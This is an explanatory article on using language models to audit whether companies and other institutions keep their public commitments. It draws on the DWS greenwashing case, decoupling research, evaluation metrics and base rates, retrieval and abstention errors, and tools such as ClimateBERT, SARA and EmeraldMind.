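# Using AI to audit whether institutions live up to their stated commitments: benefits and risks

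## What is an audit of ethical consistency?

An audit of ethical consistency compares what an institution says about its own behaviour with what it does. Regulators, investors, journalists and campaigners have long done this by hand, usually one institution at a time. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that are trained on text and can read, classify and write it. They can now do much of the reading, so an auditor can compare far more statements with far more records.

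The German asset manager DWS, majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, shows what the comparison involves. In December 2019, its American subsidiary paid for an interview with one of its senior leaders in an investment magazine, titled "When ESG is in your DNA". ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the non-financial factors some investors want fund managers to weigh. The executive described an in-house rating tool, the ESG Engine, and said every DWS investment team used it to make decisions. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the published version still said "every", and the firm did not notice. A policy on its website also required research analysts to include material ESG factors in their valuation models, recommendations and reports.

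The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that some people in senior portfolio management at DWS did not know the policy existed (*In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc*, 2023). In 2018 and 2019, the team responsible for ESG integration was one employee in Frankfurt. A larger team sampled research notes from 2020 and found that only about 54% of those on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. The firm left both the policy and the interview online. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and paid a $19 million penalty. Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS a further $27 million for the same behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025). DWS (2025) accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing "was sometimes exuberant".

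The interview and the policy were *commitments*, which are public statements by an institution about what it does, will do or values. *Conduct* is what the institution did, as far as records, measurements or witnesses show, and a *consistency audit* compares the two. This evidence can be incomplete. An analyst may have thought hard about a company's carbon emissions and written nothing down, and the SEC noted that the firm had no way to tell. It therefore helps to distinguish a *flag*, a system's output indicating that conduct may not match a commitment, from a *finding*, the conclusion that it does not, which someone reaches after checking the flag. The counts of 54% and 21% would justify a flag, but the SEC also based its findings on other evidence, including missing controls and staff who disagreed about whose job the policy was. A finding is also different from a charge of lying, since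 the provisions that the SEC applied require no intent to deceive, and the German prosecutors identified only negligence.

### Three comparisons

"Every team uses the tool" is a factual claim, so an auditor checks it against the record. The policy was a standing promise to clients about how analysts would work, so the auditor checks whether the firm kept it. "ESG is in our DNA" expresses a value, so the auditor compares it with how people in the firm work day to day.

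The factual claim is the easiest of these to check because it is already true or false when someone makes it. One team that ignored the tool would be enough to make "every" false. But checking the claim requires records, and the DWS subsidiary had no documented process for confirming that its staff had consulted the tool's ratings, so an outsider would have found little to look up.

Auditing a promise requires following it over time. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,000 forward-looking claims from the documents that companies file before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators, working mostly from the companies' later annual reports, judged that 36.9% of the claims were delivered, 29.6% partly delivered, 3.1% not delivered and 0.7% reversed. They could not settle the remaining 29.7%, largely because the study's rules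 do not count missing evidence as failure or treat a promise as broken before its deadline. The 3.1% is not good evidence that companies keep their word, because companies write their own annual reports and may leave out their failures. The sample also favoured filings with a letter from the founder or chief executive, which tend to be aspirational.

It may be unclear what evidence would show whether an institution lives up to a professed value. Kannan and colleagues sort claims by how directly later evidence can test them. A plan to launch a named product in a named country by a given quarter is directly verifiable. An aim to expand abroad is indirectly verifiable, because someone must decide how much expansion is enough. "We strive to revolutionize sustainable living" is aspirational, with no clear outside condition that would make it true or false. An auditor who wants to test such a sentence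 must first decide which acts would count as living up to it. Because the auditor makes that decision, not the company, the audit can unintentionally hold the company to the auditor's interpretation of its words.

### How it differs from other audits

A consistency audit checks an institution against standards it set for itself, whereas a financial audit checks accounts against accounting rules that many companies share. The consistency auditor is also often an outsider with only public documents, while a financial auditor normally has access to the books.

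Ordinary fact-checking is closer to an audit of ethical consistency because it also starts from a statement. The difference, according to Kannan and colleagues, is that most automated methods of checking claims assume a fixed body of evidence, whereas the evidence on a promise may appear years after it was made. A verdict on a promise therefore reflects the evidence available on a given date, and a later report can overturn it.

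A consistency audit uses an AI model to examine an institution, whereas an audit of an AI system examines the software itself. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) is an audit of AI systems, though it also compares words with deeds. The models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. The institution examined in a consistency audit may itself build AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is a consistency audit because it scored AI companies on pledges they had made to the US government. Their scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

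A consistency audit is hardest to distinguish from a test against an *imposed standard*, one set by someone other than the audited institution, such as a government or an investor. *SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the accounting firm PwC uses across its sustainability-assurance practice in Germany. European Union reporting standards contain roughly 1,700 requirements, and a subset applies to each company. For each requirement, the system searches the company's draft report for relevant passages and proposes a verdict: fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled. The company wrote none of these requirements and can fail one without breaking any promise. But much of the software could stay the same if someone replaced the requirements with the company's own promises and the draft report with records of its conduct, and a reader couldn't tell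 from the form of a flag which kind of test produced it.

The two can also overlap. The SEC punished the DWS subsidiary under an outside law, but that law forbids misleading clients, so the SEC tested the firm against its own marketing. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) quotes an SEC official as saying that investment advisers "must ensure that their actions conform to their words". The SEC objected that the firm had not done what it advertised. Whether the firm should have cared about ESG at all was a separate question, of the kind a consistency audit leaves open.

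### Decoupling

Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice *decoupling*. The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who had studied schools. They argued that organisations adopt formal policies to show that they conform to what society expects, then keep daily work separate so that it can go on undisturbed. The paper also proposes, according to AcaWiki's summary *Institutionalized organizations*, that such organisations try to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders. If that is right, auditors will tend to find the thinnest records where the gap between policy and practice is widest. The DWS subsidiary's missing controls fit this pattern, though one case cannot confirm it.

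Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, measured the gap between what large American corporations announced and what they did. They studied share buyback programmes, in which a board announces that the company will buy a certain number of its own shares. The announcement gives no dates, and the company may then buy only a small fraction of the shares or none. Firms carried out less of what they had announced when the chief executive had more power over the board, and also when their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had done the same. In earlier work on long-term incentive plans for executives, the two researchers had found that companies never granted any shares under 54% of the plans. A company's share price could rise when it adopted a policy and keep the gain even though the company did not carry the policy out.

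A buyback programme that buys nothing is a *symbolic* action. *Artificial Intelligence-Based ESG Greenwashing Detection*, by Sari, Sholihin and colleagues, describes symbolic actions as ceremonial adherence to social norms and *substantive* actions as measurable acts and real investments of resources. Greenwashing generally means giving a misleading impression of environmental performance, and the paper defines it as the difference between symbolic and substantive actions. Commitment language alone does little to distinguish a company that acts from one that only talks, because most companies use it. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) sorted companies into eight groups by market value and used language models to detect commitment language. The models found it in 100% of the largest companies, a group of only 21, in 80.6% of the smallest, and in over 80% of every group.

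A consistency audit does not detect a second gap, between means and ends. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that this gap is more common and more consequential than the one between policy and practice, which has drawn attention away from it. An organisation may follow its policy fully while the policy does nothing to advance its goal. If every DWS analyst had filled in an ESG section in every note, the firm would have passed a check on its policy, but its portfolios might have been the same. Bromley and Powell add that efforts to monitor activities whose contribution to goals is unclear make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and often divert resources from their core goals. More auditing could therefore widen the gap between means and ends.

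### Who runs such audits, and what they cost

Regulators and prosecutors want findings that will stand up in a legal dispute, and sometimes a rough idea of where to look. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) cites a sweep of 247 businesses by Australia's consumer regulator, which found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them. Investors care about the risk to their holdings and can act on a probability well short of proof. Journalists need a case they can document and defend. Campaigners want leverage over an institution, and governments that have secured voluntary pledges want to know who kept them. Firms check themselves to find gaps between their claims and practices before anyone else does, as DWS did in 2020, but this helps only if they then correct the practice or withdraw the claim. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and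 Insight* (2025) proposes an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would monitor Greek administrative decisions and flag unusual spending for citizens and watchdog groups. Much of what it would flag is departure from an agency's past habits, which doesn't necessarily break a commitment.

The amount of reading required used to limit all of them. The average share-offering document in Kannan and colleagues' collection has about 208,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and contains 101 forward-looking claims, and checking those claims requires reading years of later filings. Commercial ESG ratings, the usual shortcut, leave out most companies in some countries. For Indonesian listed companies between 2017 and 2022, Sari and colleagues found scores for 272 of 3,759 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), or about 7%.

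LLMs have made the reading cheap. Hillebrand and colleagues ran SARA on two sustainability reports with a total of 874 annotated requirements, which took seven and a half minutes and cost $19.60. Auditors otherwise do this work mostly by hand, and they repeat it for each revised draft, of which there are typically three to six. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) compares prices directly, though in a distant field. It put the cost of extracting data from a scientific paper at $1.17 by machine, against $7.20 for 21.6 minutes of a person's time.

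These machine prices don't include the time a person spends checking the output. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), writing about government agencies, observes that the cost of oversight has historically grown at least as fast as the complexity of what is overseen, and that AI changes this only if the cost now grows more slowly. If each flag still takes an hour to check, checking ten times as many flags takes ten times as long. An auditor's savings depend heavily on how many of the flags are wrong.

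### How to score a flagging system

Counting a system's wrong flags requires *ground truth*, the set of trusted labels against which its answers are scored. People usually supply these labels, and people disagree. Kannan and colleagues had three annotators read each filing and kept the passages that at least two had marked. The problem is worse for greenwashing because no dataset of verified cases exists, as Calamai and colleagues point out. Researchers instead score their systems on stand-ins, such as whether a sentence is vague.

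Suppose a company has made 100 commitments and broken 10 of them. A system raises 20 flags, and 8 of the flags are right.

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- *Recall* is the share of real cases that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

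The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that flagged all 100 commitments would have perfect recall and 10% precision. The plain average of these is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is very misleading when broken commitments are rare. The system in the example gets 86 of the 100 right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 90 right.

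Which error matters more depends on the user. Hillebrand and colleagues favour recall, because an auditor can quickly dismiss a wrong suggestion but may never notice a passage that the system missed. Wrong flags would matter more to a newspaper that printed them unchecked, since each would be a false accusation.

AI models can score low even on the preliminary task of finding the commitments. Kannan and colleagues asked ten models to pick out forward-looking claims from whole filings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1, at 27.60 out of 100, with a precision of 17.48% and a recall of 65.61%. At those rates, it would pick out about 380 passages from a filing with 101 claims, and about 66 of them would be right. The test did not include the strongest models on sale in 2026, which may well do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 75% of the claims about market opportunity but only 40% of those about governance,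 workforce and culture, the category that nine of the ten models missed most often.

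## How does an AI system compare words with deeds?

An AI system that audits consistency usually works in six steps. It collects an institution's statements, extracts the commitments, retrieves evidence about conduct, matches that evidence to each commitment, gives a verdict or abstains, and combines the verdicts into a score. EmeraldMind, which handles sustainability claims, and PledgeTracker, which handles political promises, perform some of these steps. The software that Kannan and colleagues built for their study of share-offering documents performs nearly all of them.

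In an invented example, a supermarket chain writes in its 2021 annual report, "We will cut emissions from our delivery vans by 30% by 2025, and we expect demand for home delivery to keep growing."

### Collecting statements and extracting commitments

Collection starts with an institution's name and produces a dated archive of its statements. The usual errors are missing statements and wrong versions. For example, an auditor who worked from the DWS reviewers' draft, which said "most" instead of "every", would have tested a claim the firm never made in public.

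Extraction turns the archive into a list of separate commitments, each with its date and its place in the source. Kannan and colleagues' software splits a filing into numbered units of about a sentence. The model returns only the numbers of the units that contain claims, and the software copies the text, so the model can't reword what the company wrote. The model can still merge two commitments into one. If the supermarket had also promised to recycle all its packaging, a single verdict on both promises could hide that it had kept only one.

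An extracted claim can also lose its context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", it looks false once a search finds that he opposes rules on healthcare. Their extraction tool, Claimify, adds the missing context where it can. When a sentence has several possible meanings, the tool checks whether readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on one. If not, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This is sensible for fact-checking, but in an audit it leaves the vaguest promises unchecked.

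The system must also sort statements into facts, predictions and promises. The supermarket promised to cut emissions but only predicted that demand would grow. If demand falls, its prediction was wrong, but it hasn't broken a promise. Kannan and colleagues' outcome labels don't make this distinction. Claims about finances and growth, such as an expectation of rising revenue, make up 41.7% of their collection, so a claim can be labelled "not delivered" just because business was bad.

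An AI system also needs to distinguish plans from finished actions. If it mistakes one for the other, it will look for results too early and may flag a company that still has years left to deliver. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (2025) labels corporate actions as planned, implemented or indeterminate, and *ESGPT* (2026) sorts promises by when someone could verify them, from "already" to "more than 5 years".

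### Retrieving and matching evidence

Next, the system looks for records of what the institution did. Most systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. RAG lets a model use records that are newer or more specific than anything in its training data.

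Kannan and colleagues' system splits a company's later annual reports and, optionally, web pages into passages of about 700 characters. It ranks the passages once by the words they share with the claim and once by similarity of meaning. Each ranking gives a passage 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) points, and the system adds the two scores. A passage ranked third both times scores 2/63, or 0.0317, slightly more than one ranked first and tenth, which scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. The system gives the top eight passages to the model that decides the verdict, which receives no other text from those documents.

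An AI system's typical error is to miss the decisive passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) checked 293 claims twice with the same small model. The system was 17 to 29 percentage points less accurate when it searched full collections, such as 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, than when it searched small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected. Letting it search repeatedly didn't recover the loss. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the retrieved passages with annotators' evidence, and the accuracy of two older Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points. Retrieving bad evidence can also be worse than retrieving none. On climate claims from social media, the same two models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with retrieved passages than with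 the claim alone.

Matching then removes passages about the wrong actor, date or scope. Suppose the search for evidence about the supermarket finds that "group emissions fell 12% in 2023". That figure covers shops as well as vans, and the deadline is 2025, so it can't show that the company broke its promise. Shared names also cause errors. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a system checking whether "Miller has been described as an architect", a claim shortened from a sentence about Stephen Miller and US immigration policy. The system finds a John Miller who designs buildings and declares the claim true.

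In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, then used strict matching to check the resulting 77,272 claims against official filings. Before reaching a verdict, their software checks whether the claim and the filing match on company, reporting period, definition of the metric, accounting basis, scope, units and version of the source. A mismatch on any of these doesn't count as a contradiction. When people reviewed 200 of the claims labelled "refuted", they agreed with the label for 188, or 94%. Most of the disagreements were about the reporting period, the definition of the metric, or evidence that was relevant but not sufficient.

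### Reaching a verdict or abstaining

At the verdict step, a model receives one commitment with its evidence and returns an outcome with reasons. In Kannan and colleagues' system, the model must quote word for word from each passage it relies on, and the software rejects any quotation that isn't in the passage. This check catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the verdict.

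Eight models judged 1,000 claims this way, and their verdicts matched the human ones for between 18.1% and 44.1% of the claims. Answering "delivered" every time would have matched 36.9%, at least as many as three of the eight models did. The test left out the strongest models of late 2026, and some models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so better systems may score much higher. But new models also make claims that their sources don't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 that covers the latest models of four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Even when given the source document, these models had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

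A system should *abstain*, or decline to give a verdict, when the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes six reasons why a question may be unanswerable, and at least three apply to commitments: necessary context is missing, the wording has several readings, or the question is inherently subjective. Whether a promise has been kept may also be unanswerable because its deadline hasn't passed.

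Models often answer when they should abstain. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, telling them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions that the documents couldn't settle. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found a much lower rate. When they removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims, their systems gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Models may be less likely to answer when the passages are plainly off the subject than when they nearly answer the question.

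Training partly explains why models give verdicts without enough evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that developers usually train fact-checking models only on claims with complete evidence, so nothing penalises a model for keeping its verdict when the evidence is removed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining.

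An AI system can also fail by abstaining too often. In the first of the two studies by Pavlíček and colleagues, the system wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a definite verdict and an automatic safeguard overruled it. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions. The model correctly rejected the claim in its reasoning but entered "supported" as its verdict. The safeguard found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

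### Why missing evidence is not a breach

Suppose the system finds nothing about the supermarket's vans. The company may have broken its promise, but it may also have kept the promise without reporting it, or reported it in a document that the search missed. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries written by AI, allows its model to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the model must answer "insufficient". Without this rule, a model tends to treat a lack of evidence as refutation, which inflates the number of claims judged false.

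An institution's silence about a promise is usually only weak evidence that it broke the promise. Suppose that institutions break 5% of their promises, and that they publish nothing about 90% of the promises they break and 60% of those they keep. Finding nothing then raises the chance that a promise was broken from 5% to about 7%.

An AI system may wrongly report that information does not exist. In Luo and colleagues' study, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote 132 times in its memos that a company had not disclosed a figure when the figure was in the documents it was given. In one memo, it wrote three times that Home Depot had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release listed it as 0.8%.

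The exception is a promise to publish something. If a company promises a safety report every year and releases none, it has broken that promise. The auditor still has to show that the search covered every place the report could have appeared.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If institutions keep most of their commitments, even a system that seems accurate can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 commitments, of which 5% are broken, and the system catches 80% of the broken ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 400 broken commitments and 950 kept ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

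- Of the 500 broken commitments, it flags 400.
- Of the 9,500 others, it flags 950.
- It therefore raises 1,350 flags, of which 400, or about 30%, are right.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| The system catches every broken commitment | 500 | 950 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of the rest, not 10% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
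| 20% of commitments are broken, not 5% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

Catching every breach barely helps, because the false flags come from the much larger group of unbroken commitments. Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% helps far more. The 5% assumption is not extreme. Annotators judged 3.8% of the claims in Kannan and colleagues' unrepresentative sample to be not delivered or reversed.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is achievable for some kinds of claim. Luo and colleagues' software labelled 1,063 claims "refuted". If 6% of those labels were wrong, as in the sample that people reviewed, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the claims it checked. But it mostly compared figures and statements with a fixed set of official documents, and a promise to treat staff with respect can't be checked that way.

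Small error rates also add up across an institution's commitments. If a system wrongly flags 1% of kept commitments and its errors are independent, an institution that has kept all 100 of its commitments has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance is lower if errors cluster. The Codex memos averaged about 63 claims, of which 1.77% were refuted. If those errors had been independent, about 68% of the memos would have contained at least one refuted claim, but Luo and colleagues found that 37% did.

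### Combining verdicts into a score

Kannan and colleagues' software can combine its verdicts on a company's claims into a single score. A delivered claim earns 1 point, a partly delivered one 0.5, an undelivered one 0, and a reversed one −0.5. The software then averages these points, weighting directly verifiable claims at 1.0, indirectly verifiable ones at 0.6 and aspirational ones at 0.3. It leaves out claims it could not settle. The software's instructions describe the weights as modelling choices, not a calibrated measure of credibility.

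Under the rule on missing evidence, the auditor leaves out unsettled claims, but this makes the score depend heavily on what the auditor could test. Human annotators could settle 703 of the 1,000 claims, and their verdicts on those give an unweighted score of 0.73. If companies had delivered all of the other 297, the score would be 0.81, and if they had delivered none, it would be 0.51. A company can also raise its score by publishing nothing about its failures, since the average then excludes them. Auditors therefore need to report how many commitments they tested, and which ones, alongside any score they publish.

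The average also doesn't show which promises failed. A company that breaks one of ten promises scores 0.9 whether that promise was about office recycling or factory safety. The total can also be plausible even when individual verdicts are wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 37.5% of the 1,000 claims had been delivered, almost the same share as the human annotators did, but its verdicts matched theirs for only 35.1% of the claims.

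### Forethought's reliability tracker

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a score of this kind for the general public. Its "reliability tracking" tool would appear in a web browser and show the record of a politician, pundit, chief executive or organisation, with health warnings for the unreliable. The software would work in four steps:

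1. Compile a database of the actor's public statements.
2. Sample and date specific claims, and sort them into types such as facts, predictions and promises.
3. Score them with a language model. Do the facts agree with primary sources? Did the predictions come true? Did the actor keep the promises on time?
4. Combine the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim, and let users inspect and adjust the method.

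The separate ratings are useful because they keep a bad forecast from counting as a broken promise. The tool could also report patterns, such as an actor who is reliable on one topic but regularly overpromises on another. Forethought considers the design more or less feasible with existing technology and expects the harder problems to be social: persuading people to use the tool, earning their trust and avoiding lawsuits. It suggests starting with a narrow group of users, such as finance companies that trade on what firms say.

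Forethought would score a vague claim by taking a weighted average across its plausible readings. Suppose the supermarket had promised only to cut its van emissions "substantially", and then cut them by 20%. The system gives a 40% weight to the reading "at least 10%", 40% to "at least 30%" and 20% to "at least 50%". The company satisfied only the first reading, so it scores 0.4. A competitor that promised exactly 30% and also cut 20% scores 0. If both had cut 40%, the vague company would score 0.8 and the specific one 1. Vagueness thus works like insurance, and a company that expects to miss its target gains from it. Giving half a point for a partly kept promise narrows the gap but does not close it, since the 20% cut then earns the vague company 0.7 and the specific one 0.5.

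The average is therefore closer to an estimate of how many readers would think the company kept its word than a fair measure of whether it did, and even that estimate depends on weights the auditor chose. US consumer law treats ambiguity differently. If an advertisement conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection regulator, holds the seller liable for the false one. This removes the reward for vagueness, but it would be harsh to apply it to every statement of values, since a reasonable reader can often read more into a broad aspiration than the institution promised. It would be fairer to show the verdict under each reading and to report separately how many of the institution's commitments were too vague to test.

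When the facts are disputed, Forethought suggests letting users choose the sources they trust, marking some questions as controversial, or both. Marking a question as controversial is a form of abstention and gives the reader useful information. Letting users choose sources makes the tool less effective at its purpose, which is to discourage dishonesty by exposing it. If each reader's sources determine the score, an institution may look unreliable mainly to people who already distrust it.

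An actor could game its score by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting statements that have aged badly. Forethought suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. An independent archive can detect deletions, but not promises that a company weakened before publishing them. Companies already write with software in mind. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that machine downloads of US corporate filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. After researchers published a dictionary in 2011 for measuring the tone of financial documents, companies with many machine readers reduced the negative tone that such software detects. A tracker could similarly lead companies to replace dates and percentages with aspirations, which is another reason not to give vague promises partial credit.

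Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would involve hundreds to tens of thousands of claims and cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. That seems plausible for the model's work, but human checking would add to it. At 20 minutes each, the 1,350 flags in the example above would take 450 hours to check. Sampling, which Forethought suggests for large records, would reduce both the expense and the checking time. But a sample of 200 commitments would contain only about 10 broken ones, too few to compare institutions closely, and it could easily miss the promise a particular reader cares about.

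## How well can AI detect misleading sustainability claims?

AI systems are good at finding sustainability claims in company documents and sorting them by subject. Researchers don't know how often these systems are right when they judge a claim misleading, because there is no large set of proven cases to test them on, so they are tested on stand-ins instead. Several of the 61 studies that Calamai and colleagues reviewed proposed warning signs of greenwashing, such as an unusually positive tone, but few compared those signs with actual cases.

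Proven cases of greenwashing are hard to collect. Researchers disagree about what counts, and the fact that makes a claim misleading may be many pages away or in another document, so labelling takes experts, who may still disagree. Researchers who publish a list of offenders also risk a defamation suit. Calamai and colleagues suggest using the judgments of regulators and investigative journalists, who have already weighed the evidence. But *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that this approach misses companies that mislead the public without breaking the law or causing a scandal. If a test set labels every company they haven't identified as honest, a system that correctly spots an undetected case is scored as wrong.

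### What the wording of a report can show

The first automated studies counted environmental terms. In 2021, Webersinke and colleagues introduced ClimateBERT, a small language model with extra training on climate news, research abstracts and corporate reports. Researchers then trained versions of it to judge whether a paragraph is about climate, whether it contains a commitment or an action, and whether it is specific.

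Models of this kind recognise climate-related text almost perfectly, but Calamai and colleagues note that simple keyword methods reach about 80% of their performance. Much of the task therefore depends on vocabulary. ClimateBERT labels a sentence about making 10 million solar panels as climate-related and the same sentence about computers as unrelated, although both only report a company's output. Another system scored tweets by how closely their style matched a theoretical profile of deceptive writing, and gave a high greenwashing score to one that only invited people to read about a company's low-carbon commitment on its website.

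Julia Bingler and colleagues used ClimateBERT to measure *cheap talk*, statements that are easy to make and commit the speaker to nothing that can be checked. Their index is the share of a company's commitments that are not specific. If 30 of 40 commitments give no concrete details, the company scores 0.75. Companies with more cheap talk also had more negative news coverage and, according to *Discourse vs emissions*, faster-growing emissions. These correlations suggest that the index measures a real difference between companies.

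However, the labels behind the index are unreliable. When people sorted paragraphs into specific and non-specific, their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained model reached an F1 of 77%, close to the scores of much simpler methods. The index also penalizes vague promises rather than broken ones. If a company kept a promise to "reduce waste" but broke a promise to cut waste by 20% by 2025, the index would count only the first against it.

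*Discourse vs emissions* applied the ClimateBERT classifiers to one report from each of 828 US-listed companies and compared the results with emissions data. Heavy emitters made more commitments, although the researchers had expected them to be vaguer or to avoid commitments. The classifiers counted about 82% of companies as committed in the lowest classes of direct emissions, and more than 90% from the third of the eight classes upwards.

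This finding doesn't show that heavy emitters are breaking their commitments. They face more pressure to publish a plan, and a company with high emissions in 2023 may be cutting them as fast as it promised. To test the promise, an auditor would need emissions from the baseline year and the target year, but the study used a single year. It also classified reports roughly, counting a report as committed only if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs contained a commitment. More than half of the companies that missed this threshold had published an emissions-reduction or net-zero target.

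Companies can also change their wording without changing their conduct, so a classifier needs to work on language unlike its training data. *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by withholding whole sustainability topics from training. The models had to identify the topics in a passage and label the company's action on each as implemented, planned or indeterminate. T5, an older language model, scored an F1 of 64.5 out of 100 on familiar topics and 44.7 on new ones.

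Braun and colleagues then trained the model to represent passages with the same labels as similar and to preserve their order from vague talk to finished action. T5's scores rose to 67.6 and 49.0, still almost 19 points apart. For two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the method slightly lowered the score on new topics. Deliberate evasion may be even harder to handle than the unfamiliar subjects in these tests. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang (2025) used a language model to greenwash climate disclosures and found that comparing companies' answers in pairs was more robust to this than scoring each answer numerically.

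### When models disagree about what a commitment is

Models may differ even on whether a passage contains a commitment. *ESGPT* gives the example of a company's statement that all staff in safety-sensitive positions receive training, and that only those whom assessors have approved may do safety-sensitive tasks unsupervised. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 classified the passage as containing no target, commitment or promise. The specialist model ESGPT, which has only 8 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 examples, classified it as containing one, which matched the benchmark's official label.

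Both answers are defensible. The passage makes no explicit promise about the future, but it does state what the company does, which an auditor could check by asking who worked unsupervised and whether they had been approved. ESGPT also had an advantage because its training data included French and Japanese passages from PromiseEval, a labelling project that supplied some of the benchmark's English questions about promises. It may have learned that project's conventions instead of getting better at understanding text. The instruction in this example didn't define "commitment", and an auditor could prevent much of the disagreement by including a definition.

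In another example, all five models made the opposite mistake. They classed a passage as a climate commitment or action when the company was only summarising a United Nations report on what limiting warming to 1.5°C would involve, such as phasing out coal. An audit with this error would hold the company to a promise it never made.

Across all the commitment tasks, ESGPT was right 73.4% of the time, GPT-4.1 68.7% and GPT-5.1 67.7%. On tasks that involved weighing claims and evidence, ESGPT's accuracy fell to 59.4% and GPT-5.1's to 45.5%. The comparison did not include the leading models of late 2026, which might do better, but the auditor would still need to tell a more capable model which definition to use.

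### EmeraldMind

Classifying the wording of a claim can't show whether it is true. A system needs evidence for that, and sustainability reports are long and hard to read accurately. *ESG-Bench* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 270 questions about such reports. Human annotators judged 46.7% of the answers correct and 34.8% incomplete, and found invented or unsupported information in 15.6%. The researchers had varied the phrasing of the questions to make such errors more likely.

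*EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes software that organises evidence before it receives a claim to check. The software turns 37 ESG reports into a *knowledge graph*, a network in which points represent things such as companies, factories, goals and measurements, and links represent the relations between them. One link might record that a company reported emissions of 2,300 tonnes in 2025. The software allows only certain types of point and link, which helps it keep targets separate from results. The graph has 53,748 points, 46% of which are performance measurements.

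Suppose the claim is "Company X reduced its CO₂ emissions by 30% in 2023". The system works in four steps:

1. It finds Company X in the graph and identifies what the claim is about, in this case an emissions measurement.
2. It searches for points of that type within three links of the company and keeps up to three that most resemble the claim.
3. It gives these points to a language model, along with the chains of links that connect them to the company.
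4. The model answers "greenwashing" or "not greenwashing" with a justification, or abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

A second version gives the model eight passages of ordinary text from the company's reports instead. A hybrid version runs both, and a judge model picks the answer with the better justification.

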